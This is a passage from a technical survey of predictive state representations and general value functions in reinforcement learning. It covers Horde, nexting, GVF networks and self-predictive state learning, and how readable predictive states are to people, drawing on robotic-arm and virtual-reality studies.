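They also trained eight demons to control the robot, each to maximize the reading of a different sensor. All eight learned near-optimal policies while the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps. A single demon took about 25,000 steps when it controlled the robot during learning, so training all eight one after another would have taken about twice as long.

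Modayil, White and Sutton tested predictions on a much larger scale in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2011). "Nexting" is a psychologists' term for the way people and animals continually predict what is about to happen to them. The robot made two thousand predictions, covering all its sensors and many other features, over periods from 0.1 to 8 seconds. At ten steps a second, an 8-second period corresponds to a discount of 0.9875. Each prediction used six thousand features, making 12 million weights in total, yet a laptop could update all the weights more than ten times a second. Most of the learning took place within 30 minutes. Modayil and colleagues found that one set of features could predict many different signals accurately.

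Those predictions all concerned the robot's current way of behaving. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) notes that the original Horde work had not tested learning on a large scale, and describes a robot that learned value functions for a thousand policies in real time.

The eighteen thousand steps are not directly comparable with the million that Wolfe and colleagues needed for a system with seven core tests. The predictions for core tests must be enough to compute every other prediction, while a GVF predicts one quantity as well as it can from features that a designer has supplied. Sutton and colleagues deliberately left PSRs out of Horde, so its predictions are knowledge that the robot has, but they are not guaranteed to form a sufficient state. Sutton and colleagues also say little about how a robot would use all these predictions.

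### From a fingertip to a doorway

Ring asks whether GVFs, which he calls forecasts, could express something as abstract as a doorway. He answers with a thought experiment about a wheeled robot in a flat world of walls and round obstacles. The robot has a camera with a narrow field of view and a finger with a touch sensor that reads 0 or 1. It can roll forward or back, turn 30 degrees left or right, or extend its finger. Ring shuffles the camera's pixels, so the robot starts with no information about what they represent.

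Every forecast is ultimately about the touch sensor. The first seven layers are:

| Layer | What the robot would do | What it predicts | Informal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extend its finger | The touch reading | Something to touch ahead |
| 2 | Turn 30° left or right | The layer 1 forecast after the turn | Something to touch on that side |
| 3 | Turn further round, 30° at a time | The neighbouring forecast after each turn | A map of what it can touch, in twelve directions |
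| 4 | Turn until it can touch something | The layer 1 forecast when it stops | Something next to the robot |
| 5 | Roll forward until layer 4 is high | The number of steps | Distance ahead |
| 6 | Turn, 30° at a time | The neighbouring distance forecast after each turn | Distance in twelve directions |
| 7 | Roll along while something stays close on one side | The number of steps | A wall beside the robot |

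A robot with these forecasts can represent the wall to its left. In layer 6, the entry at the nine o'clock position predicts how far the robot would have to roll to touch something if it first turned left three times. Layer 7 distinguishes a wall from a round obstacle, because the robot can't roll far with a round obstacle still beside it. Later layers use the distances to walls to define rooms and hallways. Layer 11 defines the robot as being in a doorway if it could touch something a short way to its left and right, and would be in a room after rolling forward a few steps.

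The robot has to learn the layers from the bottom up. At first it can only learn the layer 1 forecast, by extending its finger and comparing the touch reading with what it predicted from the camera image. Once that forecast is reliable, the robot can turn left and use the forecast as the target for layer 2. The map also lets the robot keep track of things it can't see. If someone removes an obstacle behind the robot, the robot keeps predicting the obstacle until its camera faces that way again, and then corrects the map.

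The robot can check all these forecasts by acting, but their values don't always mean what their informal names suggest. Ring gives the turning behaviour in layer 4 a 10% chance of stopping at each step. A robot with its back to a wall needs six turns to face it, so even with perfect knowledge, its forecast that it is next to something is only 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. (The published paper calls this the chance of stopping too early, but it is the chance of completing all six turns.) A person might read 0.53 as doubt about whether the wall is there. For a similar reason, the layer 7 forecast can't exceed 10, however long the wall is.

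Ring assumes that the robot has as much experience as it needs and a perfect method for learning each forecast from the available information. The thought experiment therefore gives good reason to think that forecasts can express these spatial ideas, but not that a real robot would learn them. In a real robot, errors in one layer would become errors in the targets for the next. Ring also proposes that all knowledge reduces to predictions about an agent's own sensations and actions. Twelve layers of forecasts about walls and rooms give little support to such a broad claim, which also faces Quine's objection to translating statements about the world one at a time.

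### Objects as predictions about searching

Koop applies the same approach to objects. She takes her examples from experiments in which infants show surprise when an object disappears. She divides what the infants seem to know into three stages: existence, persistence and permanence.

Koop uses "existence" to mean only that an object does not vanish while someone is looking at it. She represents the object as a sensor bit that rarely changes. Her agent's prediction that the bit will be 1 rises to 0.97 while the bit stays on, then falls to 0.40 and then 0.12 after it goes off. For a bit that changes at random, the prediction stays at 0.50, so a change is never surprising.

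Persistence means that the object is still there after the agent looks away. One of the agent's actions now looks at the object, and the others always give 0. The agent predicts what it would see if it looked. In Koop's sample run, the object vanishes at the eighth step while the agent is looking elsewhere. The prediction stays above 0.9 for five steps, then drops to 0.23 when the agent looks back. The agent can represent a sensation it is not currently having and, like an infant, can wrongly expect the object to still be there.

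Permanence covers hidden objects, so a single look is no longer enough. Koop gives the agent a search option, which tries actions at random until it senses the object or has tried every action several times. The agent "knows the ball is there" if it predicts that a search will end with it seeing the ball. She extends this to shapes that are too large to see all at once. For example, if the agent sees only the top of an E or an F, it can tell which letter it is by predicting what it would find if it searched further down.

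These examples give a precise meaning to knowledge about things the agent can't currently see, which a designer's label does not. But Koop supplies the search option and the functions that recognize shapes, her worlds are tiny, and she says she is not offering a full model of the object concept. The search option is the hardest part to extend. A ball in a locked box is still there, though a random search won't find it. Koop allows the search to be as complicated as necessary, and even to include getting help from someone else. That makes the definition more plausible but harder to check, because a failed search could mean that there was no ball or that the search wasn't good enough. The prediction also stays the same if someone swaps the ball for an identical one, and Kearney and Oxton doubt that predictions alone can supply concepts such as identity.

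### Who chooses the questions?

People chose the questions in all of this work. Sutton and Tanner treat the question network as "fixed and given". Ring wrote all 47 of his forecasts by hand and says how an agent could choose them is still an open question. Designers also supply knowledge through smaller decisions that experience doesn't correct. Ring set thresholds for how close a wall must be and how large a room is, and in the first Horde experiment the designers divided the range of the infrared sensor into 26 regions.

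In nexting, the robot predicts every sensor over several periods, so nobody has to choose each prediction individually. This rule is easy to apply, but it only produces questions about what will happen if the robot carries on as it is, not about what it would find if, for example, it turned left.

An agent could also build new questions from old ones. Sutton and Tanner suggest doing this by adding nodes to a TD network. Ring imagines an agent that learns behaviours to maximize its existing forecasts, then makes new forecasts about the results of those behaviours. This produces far too many forecasts. Ring's robot ends up with 47 forecasts and 18 options, so asking what each forecast would be after each option gives 846 questions. A second round, using the enlarged set of forecasts, gives more than 16,000.

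The agent therefore needs a way to decide which questions to keep. Discovery algorithms for PSRs keep only tests that the others can't predict, so they wouldn't add "is there a wall to my left?" to a complete set. But abstract questions are useful because they put information into a convenient form and leave out detail. Koop describes an experiment by Rafols and colleagues in a simulated office, in which an agent treated situations as the same if a set of predictions had the same values in them. The agent learned more slowly with predictions about long action sequences than with predictions about short ones, but it reached a better solution in the end. How much detail to leave out therefore depends on the task and on how much experience the agent will get.

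One option is to take the questions from the agent's task. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds on Horde, but divides that task into smaller ones and learns a value function for each. This keeps the questions relevant to the task, but gives up Horde's aim of building general knowledge about the world.

Another approach makes the question an input to the learned function. A universal value function approximator takes a state and a goal, and estimates the value of the state for reaching the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, compares this to an infinite Horde without the computation needed to run one. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024) tests the idea in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the goals are pellets in a maze. The experimenters trained a Horde on 30 randomly chosen pellets and kept the other 120 for testing.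 The resulting approximator accurately estimated the value functions for the unseen pellets. The agent could thus answer questions it had not trained on, but people had decided in advance that every question would be about reaching a pellet.

The spectral method comes closer to automating the choice of predictions, although it only combines tests that a designer has supplied. People can't interpret those combinations as they can Ring's layers, which are easy to follow largely because he chose each forecast with walls, rooms and doorways in mind.

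## Training neural networks whose state consists of predictions

Training a recurrent network only for reward doesn't constrain what its state represents. Designers who want it to hold predictions can enforce this more or less strictly. The strictest method trains each number in the state to predict a specified quantity. A looser method starts with a state that predicts future observations, then lets reward training adjust it. The loosest adds prediction as an extra training goal, which shapes the state but doesn't assign a meaning to any part of it.

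### Every number a named prediction

In *General Value Function Networks*, Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2021) require each number in a recurrent network's state to be the prediction of one general value function (GVF), the kind of long-term prediction used in Horde. They did this to make recurrent networks easier to train rather than to make them easier to interpret.

Training adjusts a network's weights using a gradient, which measures how each weight affects the error. In a recurrent network, the weights affect the current state both directly and through every earlier state, so computing the exact gradient requires going back to the first step. Programmers usually go back only *p* steps, because the computation grows in proportion to *p*. A small *p* can prevent the network from learning to remember. For example, if the office robot turns the wrong way 500 steps after its lift ride,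 and the calculation goes back only eight steps, the network can't learn from that error to store the floor number.

In a GVF network, every number in the state has its own target at every step, so training relies less on corrections that reach far back. For example, one number might answer the question "if I keep going forward until I reach a wall, will it be red?" As with the robot's prediction of the number of steps until a bump, the agent corrects each answer by comparing it with the one it gives a step later. The error for number *j* is

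$$\delta_{t,j} = c_{t+1,j} + \gamma_{t+1,j}\,s_{t+1,j} - s_{t,j}$$

where *s* is the state, *c* is the signal that the question adds up, and *γ* is the discount. The training rule, Recurrent TD, changes all the weights *θ* together:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_j \rho_{t,j}\,\delta_{t,j}\,\nabla_\theta s_{t,j}$$

Here *α* is the learning rate, and ∇ is the gradient, cut off after *p* steps. The importance-sampling ratio *ρ* corrects for the agent's own policy. For the red-wall question, if the agent goes forward half the time, *ρ* is 2 when it goes forward and 0 when it turns.

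The objective behind this rule is the mean squared projected Bellman network error. Roughly, it measures the part of the errors that small changes to the weights could remove, and it is zero when the corrections in the rule average to zero. One prediction can be the target of another, as in a TD network, but the targets cannot form a loop. Schlegel and colleagues construct two predictions that target each other, and the predicted values grow without limit.

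They trained the state on this objective alone. Further layers take the state as input and produce whatever forecast the designer wants, but errors in that forecast don't change the state. This preserves what each number means but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

Schlegel and colleagues tested how well the network forecast two artificial time series 12 steps ahead. One was the Mackey-Glass series, which comes from an equation with a time delay, and the other was the sum of four sine waves. Each number in the state was a prediction of a discounted sum of future values, and the predictions differed only in their discounts, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers compared the network with a simple recurrent network and two more elaborate kinds, the GRU and the LSTM, which have gates that control what information they keep.

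When the gradient went back only a step or so, the GVF network was significantly more accurate than the simple recurrent network on both the sine waves and the Mackey-Glass series. Letting the gradient go back further hardly changed the GVF network's accuracy but improved the simple network's. The GVF network stayed ahead on the sine waves, but the simple network was better on Mackey-Glass once the gradient went back eight steps or more. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that their choice of predictions may have suited Mackey-Glass less well.

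Another experiment used a grid world with coloured walls, like Rafols's. The network had to predict which of five colours the agent would see if it kept going forward. Its state consisted of 40 numbers, eight for each colour, which predicted seeing that colour over different timescales. The GVF network was almost perfectly accurate even when the gradient was cut off after a single step. The other networks learned noticeably more slowly than the GVF network with a cutoff of four steps, but the difference disappeared with longer cutoffs.

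The most useful comparison was with recurrent networks that learned the same GVFs as extra outputs, but whose states did not have to consist of those predictions. The extra outputs helped somewhat in the grid world, though much less than building the state out of the predictions, and gave no consistent benefit on the time series. So the GVF network's advantage did not come only from the designer's choice of what to predict.

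Its performance did depend on the questions, however. Schlegel and colleagues tried several other sets in the grid world:

| Predictions in the state | Result |
|---|---|
| The five target questions themselves | Learned only with an eight-step gradient and a better optimizer |
| The 40 predictions, without ending at a wall | Worse, because some values could reach about 100 |
| The colour seen exactly 1 to 8 steps ahead | Very poor, because the right answer was nearly always "none" |
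| 45 predictions designed by an expert | Lower final error, but no faster |

The answers to the five target questions contain all the information the network needs. But the questions are too hard to learn without a useful state, and the state isn't useful until the network has learned them. A set of predictions can therefore be useless in practice even if it is sufficient in theory.

Schlegel and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of GVFs. Their program started with 100 random GVFs, and every million steps it replaced those that contributed least to the forecasts. When it replaced a fifth of them each time, the error after 100 million steps was almost as low as with the expert's set. This result is encouraging, but the learning was very slow for such a small world. The program could also discard a prediction that another, more useful one depended on.

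### Starting from a predictive state

None of those tests involved choosing actions. In *Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks*, Hefny, Marinho and colleagues (2018) built a network that chooses them. Its recurrent part is a PSR, whose state *q* represents the probabilities of the next *k* observations for any choice of the next *k* actions. A feedforward network then turns *q* into an action.

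The network updates this state in two steps. The first, state extension, applies a learned matrix to get predictions that cover one more time step:

$$p_t = W_{\text{ext}}\,q_t$$

The second, conditioning, takes the action and observation that actually occurred and keeps only the futures consistent with them. This leaves a prediction for the *k* steps after that:

$$q_{t+1} = f_{\text{cond}}(p_t, a_t, o_t)$$

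The float/reset update combines an extension, which is the weighted sum that gives the prediction for a test with four floats, with conditioning, which is the division by the probability of the latest observation. The conditioning rule is fixed in advance, so training only has to find the matrix.

Robots with continuous sensors need a more general representation than a table of probabilities. Hefny and colleagues represent sequences of observations and actions with 1,000 random features, compress the features to 10 to 30 dimensions, and use a version of Bayes' rule that works on such features. The state as a whole still represents a prediction, but its coordinates are mixtures, as in a transformed PSR.

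Training has two phases. The agent first explores, and a pair of regressions gives the PSR a consistent starting point, much as the spectral method does. Then the agent acts on its state, and gradient descent adjusts the whole network to reduce a joint loss:

$$L = -\alpha_1 J(\pi) + \alpha_2 \sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{o}_t - o_t \rVert^2$$

*J(π)* is the expected reward of the policy, *ô* is the predicted observation, and the two *α*'s set the balance between reward and prediction accuracy. One version updates the policy and the PSR together. Another, which learned faster, updates them alternately, but the reward still affects the PSR's weights.

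Hefny and colleagues tested this on four simulated control tasks in which the agent could sense the angles of its joints but not their speeds. They compared it with GRUs of four sizes, and with policies that saw the last one, two or five observations. For each method they used the settings that earned the most reward over the whole of training. The table shows whether the best predictive network did significantly better over ten runs:

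| Task | Than a window of observations | Than a GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Yes | No |
| Hopper | Yes | Yes |
| Walker2d | No | Yes |
| Cart-Pole | Yes | No (the GRU scored higher) |

These were good results for 2018, but they don't show how a predictive state would compare with current methods. The network also often did better when Hefny and colleagues gave the policy the last few observations alongside the predictive state. They point out that a perfectly learned PSR would have made those observations redundant.

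### Does the state still predict after reward training?

Training the same weights for both reward and prediction can make the predictions less accurate. Suppose a number in the state should be a probability of 0.6, but the policy does slightly better when the number is higher. If the prediction loss is (*x* − 0.6)² and the gain in reward is 0.2*x*, the joint loss, (*x* − 0.6)² − 0.2*x*, is lowest at *x* = 0.7. The number is still labeled as the original probability, but its value is wrong, and more training on the joint loss won't correct it.

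This distortion isn't inevitable, because the policy is also learning and may come to act just as well on the correct value. It is more likely when the reward depends on something the predictions leave out. In Baisero and Amato's delivery task, no prediction of observations reveals whether the agent is carrying a load. Reward training would still favour a state that tracked the load, and the state would have to encode it in numbers that are supposed to describe future observations.

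The prediction loss in Hefny and colleagues' network does only a limited amount to preserve the state's original meaning. The state represents a prediction of *k* future steps, but the loss penalizes errors only in the next observation, because longer predictions become biased once the agent reacts to what it sees, as they did for the robot that drives only on green. Nothing directly keeps the rest of the *k*-step prediction correct. The layer that predicts the next observation from the state is also learned, so it can adapt if the state changes. A low error would therefore show that the next observation can still be predicted from the state, but not that the state still means what it did at the start.

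Some of their experiments bear on this indirectly. In Hopper, freezing the PSR after the first phase reduced the reward, so the later changes to it were useful, perhaps because the predictions improved in situations that only a better policy reaches, or because the state began to store something other than predictions. Removing the prediction loss also reduced the reward, which shows that prediction helped the policy. But Hefny and colleagues compare these versions by reward, not by how well they predict after training, so the experiments don't answer the question.

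A designer can avoid the problem by blocking the reward gradient from reaching the state, as Schlegel and colleagues in effect did with their forecasts. The state then has to be good enough without being trained on reward.

### Prediction as an extra loss

Most of the methods surveyed in *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) do not use named predictions. An encoder turns the observation or history into a state *z*, and the training loss includes a term for predicting the next state from *z* and the action. This is called self-prediction because the target is the network's own next state rather than a sensor reading.

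Ni and colleagues compare two conditions that a state can meet, where *h* is the history and a prime marks the next step:

$$P(o' \mid h,a) = P(o' \mid z,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(z' \mid h,a) = P(z' \mid z,a)$$

PSRs and belief states meet the condition on the left, observation prediction. The condition on the right, self-prediction, is also part of Sinha and Mahajan's definition of an information state. It is weaker than observation prediction, as the example of the robot that ignored the weather showed.

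Self-prediction alone is also too easy, because an encoder that outputs zero for every history can predict its next state without error. Researchers call this collapse. Training for reward as well rules out a completely constant state, because the agent has to distinguish situations with different values. Ni and colleagues prove that if a self-predictive state also gives the correct value of each action, it must contain the expected immediate reward. The agent could calculate that reward by subtracting the discounted value of the predicted next state from the value of the action.

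In practice, most methods also use a stop-gradient. If *f* is the encoder and *g* predicts the next state, the loss is

$$\lVert g(f(h),a) - \bar{f}(h') \rVert^2$$

where the bar marks a copy of the encoder that this loss can't change. The network therefore can't reduce the error by making its targets easier. Ni and colleagues prove that this prevents collapse in a simplified linear model. In simulated robot tasks, encoders with 50-number states used far fewer independent directions when they trained without the stop-gradient, and the agents earned less reward.

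The experiments compare the two kinds of prediction fairly because they change only the extra loss in the learning algorithm. With up to 256 irrelevant random numbers added to a robot's observations, self-prediction held up better than observation prediction, since it doesn't have to predict the noise. On 20 partially observable grid-world tasks with clean observations and rare rewards, observation prediction did best, self-prediction came second, and a recurrent network with no extra loss came last.

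None of these tasks used camera images. Predicting images has worked less well than predicting states, which *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) attributes to the large amount of irrelevant detail in images. Self-prediction has since spread to models that agents use for planning. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) lists several, including V-JEPA 2, which learns from video and is then used to plan robot actions, and LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder and its predictions together. Researchers are still looking for the best way to keep the state varied. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), agents learning from recorded expert behaviour received the most reward on average when self-prediction was combined with a penalty that keeps the parts of the state from duplicating each other.

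Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, restore some of the grounding in observations by training their agent, OG-SPR, to predict the next camera image as well as its own next five states. They argue that self-prediction alone doesn't tie changes in the state to changes in what the agent sees. OG-SPR applies the self-prediction loss through two small added layers, called adapters, so the main representation doesn't have to satisfy the loss directly.

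They tested it on 28 simulated control tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. The second column of scores is relative to an older method, DrQ-v2, and gives more weight to hard tasks:

| Agent | Mean score | Relative to DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| OG-SPR | 626 | 5.05 |
| OG-SPR without image prediction | 615 | 4.29 |
| OG-SPR without self-prediction | 608 | 2.62 |
| OG-SPR without adapters | 597 | 3.73 |
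| MR.Q (self-prediction) | 599 | 2.84 |
| Unnamed rival (observation prediction) | 607 | 2.65 |
| DreamerV3 | 536 | 1.94 |

Image prediction adds less than the paper's title might suggest. Removing it lowers the score by 11 points out of 626, while removing self-prediction lowers scores much more on the hard tasks. Liu and colleagues don't name the competing method that predicts observations, because it is under anonymous review, so readers can't check that comparison. On Atari games, OG-SPR did no better overall than the methods it was compared with.

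Predicting images doesn't give the numbers in the state a defined meaning either, because the decoder that turns the state and action into an image can learn to use any arrangement of those numbers. The state is therefore grounded in a weaker sense than in a PSR. The agent can check the predicted image against what it observes, but it can't check a particular number in the state, because the individual numbers aren't defined as predictions of anything.

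### What named predictions cost

The clearest evidence about performance comes from Schlegel and colleagues, who compared networks whose state consists of predictions with recurrent networks that learned the same predictions as extra outputs. Requiring every number in the state to be a prediction helped when gradients were propagated back through only a few time steps, but on the Mackey-Glass time series it reduced accuracy when they were propagated further. The benefit therefore matters most for an agent that learns continually on limited hardware, like the one Sutton has in mind, and less for a designer with enough computing power for longer gradients. Schlegel and colleagues tested only small prediction problems and left control to later work.

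Ni and colleagues give a rough idea of how much performance an agent loses when reward gradients don't train its state. On the 20 grid-world tasks, they compared agents that trained the encoder and policy jointly with agents that learned the encoder from prediction alone and froze it while learning to act. Joint training did as well or better with observation prediction, and clearly better with self-prediction. Both kinds of agent used ordinary hidden vectors as states, so the loss could be larger or smaller for states made of named predictions.

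Liu and colleagues' results suggest that even a loose constraint can restrict the representation too much. Without the adapters, self-prediction acted directly on the main representation, and the mean score was lower than with no self-prediction, although the scores relative to DrQ-v2 were higher.

None of these experiments tests all three approaches on the same control task. Hefny and colleagues used joint angles as input and compared against methods from 2018, Liu and colleagues used camera images and compared against methods from the 2020s, and the GVF network didn't choose actions. A fair test would train two versions of one agent with the same set of predictions, using them as the state in one version and as an extra loss in the other. It would measure both the reward and the accuracy of the predictions at the end of training.

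Schlegel and colleagues propose a compromise in which some numbers in the state are named predictions and the rest can be used for anything during training. This would probably recover much of the lost flexibility. But the policy could depend mostly on the unnamed numbers, and a person who read only the named ones could misjudge why the agent acted as it did.

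## What a person can read from a predictive state

A named prediction is easier to interpret than an entry in an ordinary hidden vector, but "interpret" can mean several things. Someone looking at a number in an agent's state might ask what the number is about, how the agent computed it, whether it is right, or what the agent does with it. A state can do well on one of these questions and badly on another:

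| | Predictions of core tests | Belief state over a designer's hidden states | Recurrent state trained for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the number about? | The result of an exactly defined experiment | A place or thing that the designer named | Nothing that anyone has stated |
| How did the agent compute it? | A weighted sum and a division, sometimes with negative weights | Bayes' rule, from probabilities that each have a meaning | Learned weights with no stated meaning |
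| Is it right? | The agent can repeat the experiment and count | The agent can check the observations it implies, but not the labels | There is no claim to check |
| What does the agent do with it? | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy |

The belief state is the easiest to follow step by step, because a person can see how much probability moved from one cell to the next and how much the latest observation ruled out. The float/reset update is just as short, but nobody can say what its weight of −0.0625 stands for.

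An agent's state alone does not show how the agent uses the numbers in it. The office robot's prediction about its charger could be perfectly accurate, and its policy could still ignore that prediction.

### Working out a position

After a reset and two floats, the predictive state of the float/reset system is (1, 0.5, 0.625, 0.625, 0.6875). Someone who knows the order of the tests can see that a reset now would show 0 with probability 0.5, and that a float followed by a reset would end in a 0 with probability 0.625, but none of the five numbers refers to a position.

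To find the position, a person needs the designer's model of the corridor. In that model, a reset shows 0 from every cell except cell 5, at the right-hand end, so

$$P(\text{cell 5}) = 1 - p(r0) = 0.5$$

A float and then a reset shows 1 half the time from cells 4 and 5, and never from the others. Doubling the chance of a 1 therefore gives the probability of cells 4 and 5 together, and taking away cell 5 leaves

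$$P(\text{cell 4}) = 2\,(1 - p(f0r0)) - (1 - p(r0)) = 0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$$

Similar subtractions with the longer tests put the remaining 0.25 in cell 3 and nothing in cells 1 and 2. This is the same as multiplying the predictive state by the inverse of the outcome matrix *U*.

The position a person infers from the five numbers depends on the map they use. If the map showed the corridor in mirror image, with the reset going to the left-hand end, the same numbers would mean that the agent is at the left-hand end half the time.

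Translation also magnifies errors. The formula for cell 2 is

$$8\,(1 - p(f0f0f0r0)) - 4\,(1 - p(f0f0r0)) - 4\,(1 - p(f0r0)) + (1 - p(r0))$$

With exact predictions this comes to zero. If a learned model gave 0.70 for the longest test instead of 0.6875, the prediction would be off by little more than one percentage point, but the calculated probability of cell 2 would be −0.1. This happens because the tests are nearly dependent, which also made the last two core tests so hard to discover. A learned state can therefore predict observations well enough and still give a nonsensical position.

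A predictive state sometimes can't be translated into facts about the hidden state. In Baisero and Amato's delivery task, even a person with the designer's model and perfect predictions couldn't work out from the predictive state whether the agent was carrying a load. A belief state would directly give the probability that it was.

### Asking questions as tests

A person can use a linear PSR to find the probability of any sequence of observations given a sequence of actions, even if that probability isn't one of the numbers in the state. The PSR computes it by chaining its updates. For example, suppose the agent has already floated twice. If it floats four more times and then resets, the probability that the reset gives a 0 is 0.6875, calculated with the same weighted sum that the agent uses in its update.

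This works even in a transformed PSR, whose coordinates are mixtures of predictions. In the rotated version of the two tests *r1* and *f0r1*, the state after two floats was 0.619 and 0.088. Neither number is the probability of *r1* or *f0r1*, but adding them and dividing by √2 gives 0.5, the probability that a reset shows 1. Subtracting them instead gives 0.375, the probability of a 1 after one more float. In general, if *b(h) = A p(h)* is the mixed state, then

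$$p(t \mid h) = m_t^{\top}\,p(h) = \left(m_t^{\top}A^{-1}\right) b(h)$$

The learned model supplies the weights in the brackets, so nobody needs to know *A*. A person can still get an answer to a specific question from the state, even though mixing the coordinates makes it unreadable at a glance.

A good POMDP can be used to answer the same questions. Its belief state after two floats is (0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and multiplying this by the outcomes of *r0* from each cell gives 0.5 again. The belief state also gives the agent's probable cell, so a correct POMDP is at least as useful as a PSR for answering a person's questions. Any advantage of the PSR must come from how the agent learns and checks it. A recurrent network trained only for reward has no built-in way to answer either kind of question.

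Many ordinary questions can be turned into tests with some effort. A person can't ask the office robot's PSR which floor the robot is on, but they can ask whether it would see a "4" if it went to the lift and looked at the sign. They must know the way to the lift from wherever the robot is, and they may need wildcards for everything the camera would see on the way. The person asking therefore has to supply knowledge that a designer would otherwise have put into the state. No test can explain why the robot turned left, because a test fixes the robot's actions in advance.

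### A readable question with an unreadable answer

For longer-term predictions, Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022) argue in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* that a person can always tell what a general value function (GVF) is about by inspecting its signal, policy and discount. They concede that these don't explain the prediction in everyday language.

Understanding what a GVF predicts can take considerable work, because a person has to read its policy, signal and discount together. *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch Between the Functions* (Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski, 2016) describes a control system for a robotic arm with five joints. The user can move only one joint at a time and has to switch between them. The system learns a GVF for each joint, with the policy "always switch". The signal is 1 for a single step if the user ends up moving a different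 joint, and 0 if the user goes back to the old one. The discount is 1 until the user starts moving a joint, and 0 after that. Together, these define the question "if the arm switched joints now, would the user accept it?", and the correct answer is the probability that they would.

According to Kearney, Günther and Pilarski, a person can interpret how an agent reached its answer if the answer is a weighted sum of the observations, because each weight shows how much its observation counted. If a nonlinear function transforms the observations first, the weights no longer show this, and the agent's designers can only use the after-the-fact methods they would use on any other neural network.

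Between these cases, how easily a person can read a prediction depends largely on the features. In the control system that Edwards and colleagues built, only four of about a million features are active at any moment, so a prediction is the sum of four weights. But each feature stands for a region in a space of 13 measurements, and hashing, which saves memory, maps about 52 billion possible features onto that million, so unrelated regions can share a weight. *Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb* (Parker, Edwards and Pilarski, 2019) describes a simpler arm, with one weight for each combination of 32 shoulder positions and three states of motion (clockwise, anticlockwise or still), plus a constant. A person could print those weights as a table and see exactly where the arm predicts it will hit something.

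A prediction can be wrong even when a person knows what question it answers and can trace the answer. The switching arm's predictions started at zero and rose as it learned. In one experiment, the user always wanted to switch at a certain point in the task, so the correct prediction there was 1. The arm's prediction took four visits to pass 0.3, the threshold at which it began switching by itself. Someone who read that 0.3 as a 70% chance that the user wouldn't want to switch would have been wrong, because the low value mostly reflected how little the arm had learned.

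Kearney, Günther and Pilarski think an agent should monitor its own predictions before it explains anything to others. The agent could track each prediction's variance, how fast the prediction is still being learned, and whether its errors are larger than its usual noise would explain. These measures would also be useful to a person, although they would add several more numbers to interpret for every prediction.

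How easily a person can read a predictive state also depends on who chooses the questions. *What Should I Know?* (Kearney, Koop and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent choosing its own GVFs performed at least as well as one with expertly chosen GVFs in two domains. But a question that an agent selects because it is useful may combine a signal, a policy and a discount in a way that no person has a name for.

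### What happened when people received the predictions

Kearney, Günther and Pilarski also argue from users' experience. They say users "consistently expressed a lack of trust" in systems that hid their predictions, and understood the systems and did better when the predictions were visible. The studies they cite, of robotic arms and virtual reality, support much weaker claims.

Edwards and colleagues tested feedback with one participant, an able-bodied man who controlled the arm with electrical signals from his muscles. In each three-minute trial, he repeatedly opened the gripper, moved the shoulder across and closed the gripper. He completed four trials with each of four control methods. In one method, the arm could switch joints by itself without warning. In another, it could also switch by itself, but a vibration on his forearm became more rapid as the prediction that he would accept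 a switch grew stronger.

Without the vibration, he made more errors, often because he was unsure whether the arm was about to switch. The arm switched by itself only once in the trial that Edwards and colleagues show in detail, compared with 12 times when he could feel the prediction. The vibration also significantly reduced the number of switches he had to make himself. But on average he spent about as long on switching as with an earlier method that only reordered the list of joints. He said the vibration became less essential once the arm was switching consistently, because he could anticipate the switches. Edwards and colleagues didn't measure trust.

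In a study by Parker and colleagues, five able-bodied participants moved a robotic arm back and forth inside a box. They wore blindfolds and listened to music so that they couldn't see or hear the arm. They tried to get close to each wall without hitting it hard, and the researchers measured the average load on the robot's shoulder motor. In one condition, participants got no feedback. In another, a motor on the shoulder vibrated when the load was already high. In the third, it vibrated when the arm predicted a high load over roughly the next 0.6 seconds.

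The load was significantly lower with predictive feedback than with feedback on the current load (*p* = 0.038) or with no feedback (*p* = 0.031). Participants still brought the arm to both walls, but touched them lightly. Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence that a prediction can help people act. But Parker and colleagues describe the conditions in a fixed order with predictive feedback last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

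The arm learned its predictions in a practice task, and Parker and colleagues switched learning off during the test to keep the comparison clear. They point out that if learning had continued, the arm would have stopped predicting contact with the wall once the person heeded the warnings and no longer hit it. This is because the arm predicts the load to expect given how the person behaves, and the warnings change that behaviour. Predicting what would happen if the person kept going would avoid the problem, and Parker and colleagues planned to try this with off-policy learning.

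*Learned human-agent decision-making, communication and joint action in a virtual reality environment* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2019) tested one participant, who was also a co-author. The participant collected fruit that gained or lost points depending on its ripeness, which was shown by its colour. During regular periods of darkness, only a software assistant could see the colours. The assistant learned how many points each colour was worth from examples the participant gave it, and played a sound for fruit that it predicted would gain points. In one version it always played the sound, and in another it learned when to do so.

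Kearney, Günther and Pilarski cite this as a case in which people "were able to perform better". The participant collected more fruit in the dark with either assistant, but also made multiple mistakes while learning to interpret the sounds. Pilarski and colleagues saw signs of a possible benefit only when they left out every event that lost points. They called the work a case study and didn't claim an overall improvement.

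A later pilot study, *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021), examines trust more closely. The participant, a member of the research team, had to gain heat by standing in a warm spot and step out before a cold wind arrived. An agent predicted the wind with a GVF and vibrated a hand controller when the prediction passed a threshold. The participant completed 90 five-minute trials, some without an agent and others with one of two agents that differed only in how they represented time.

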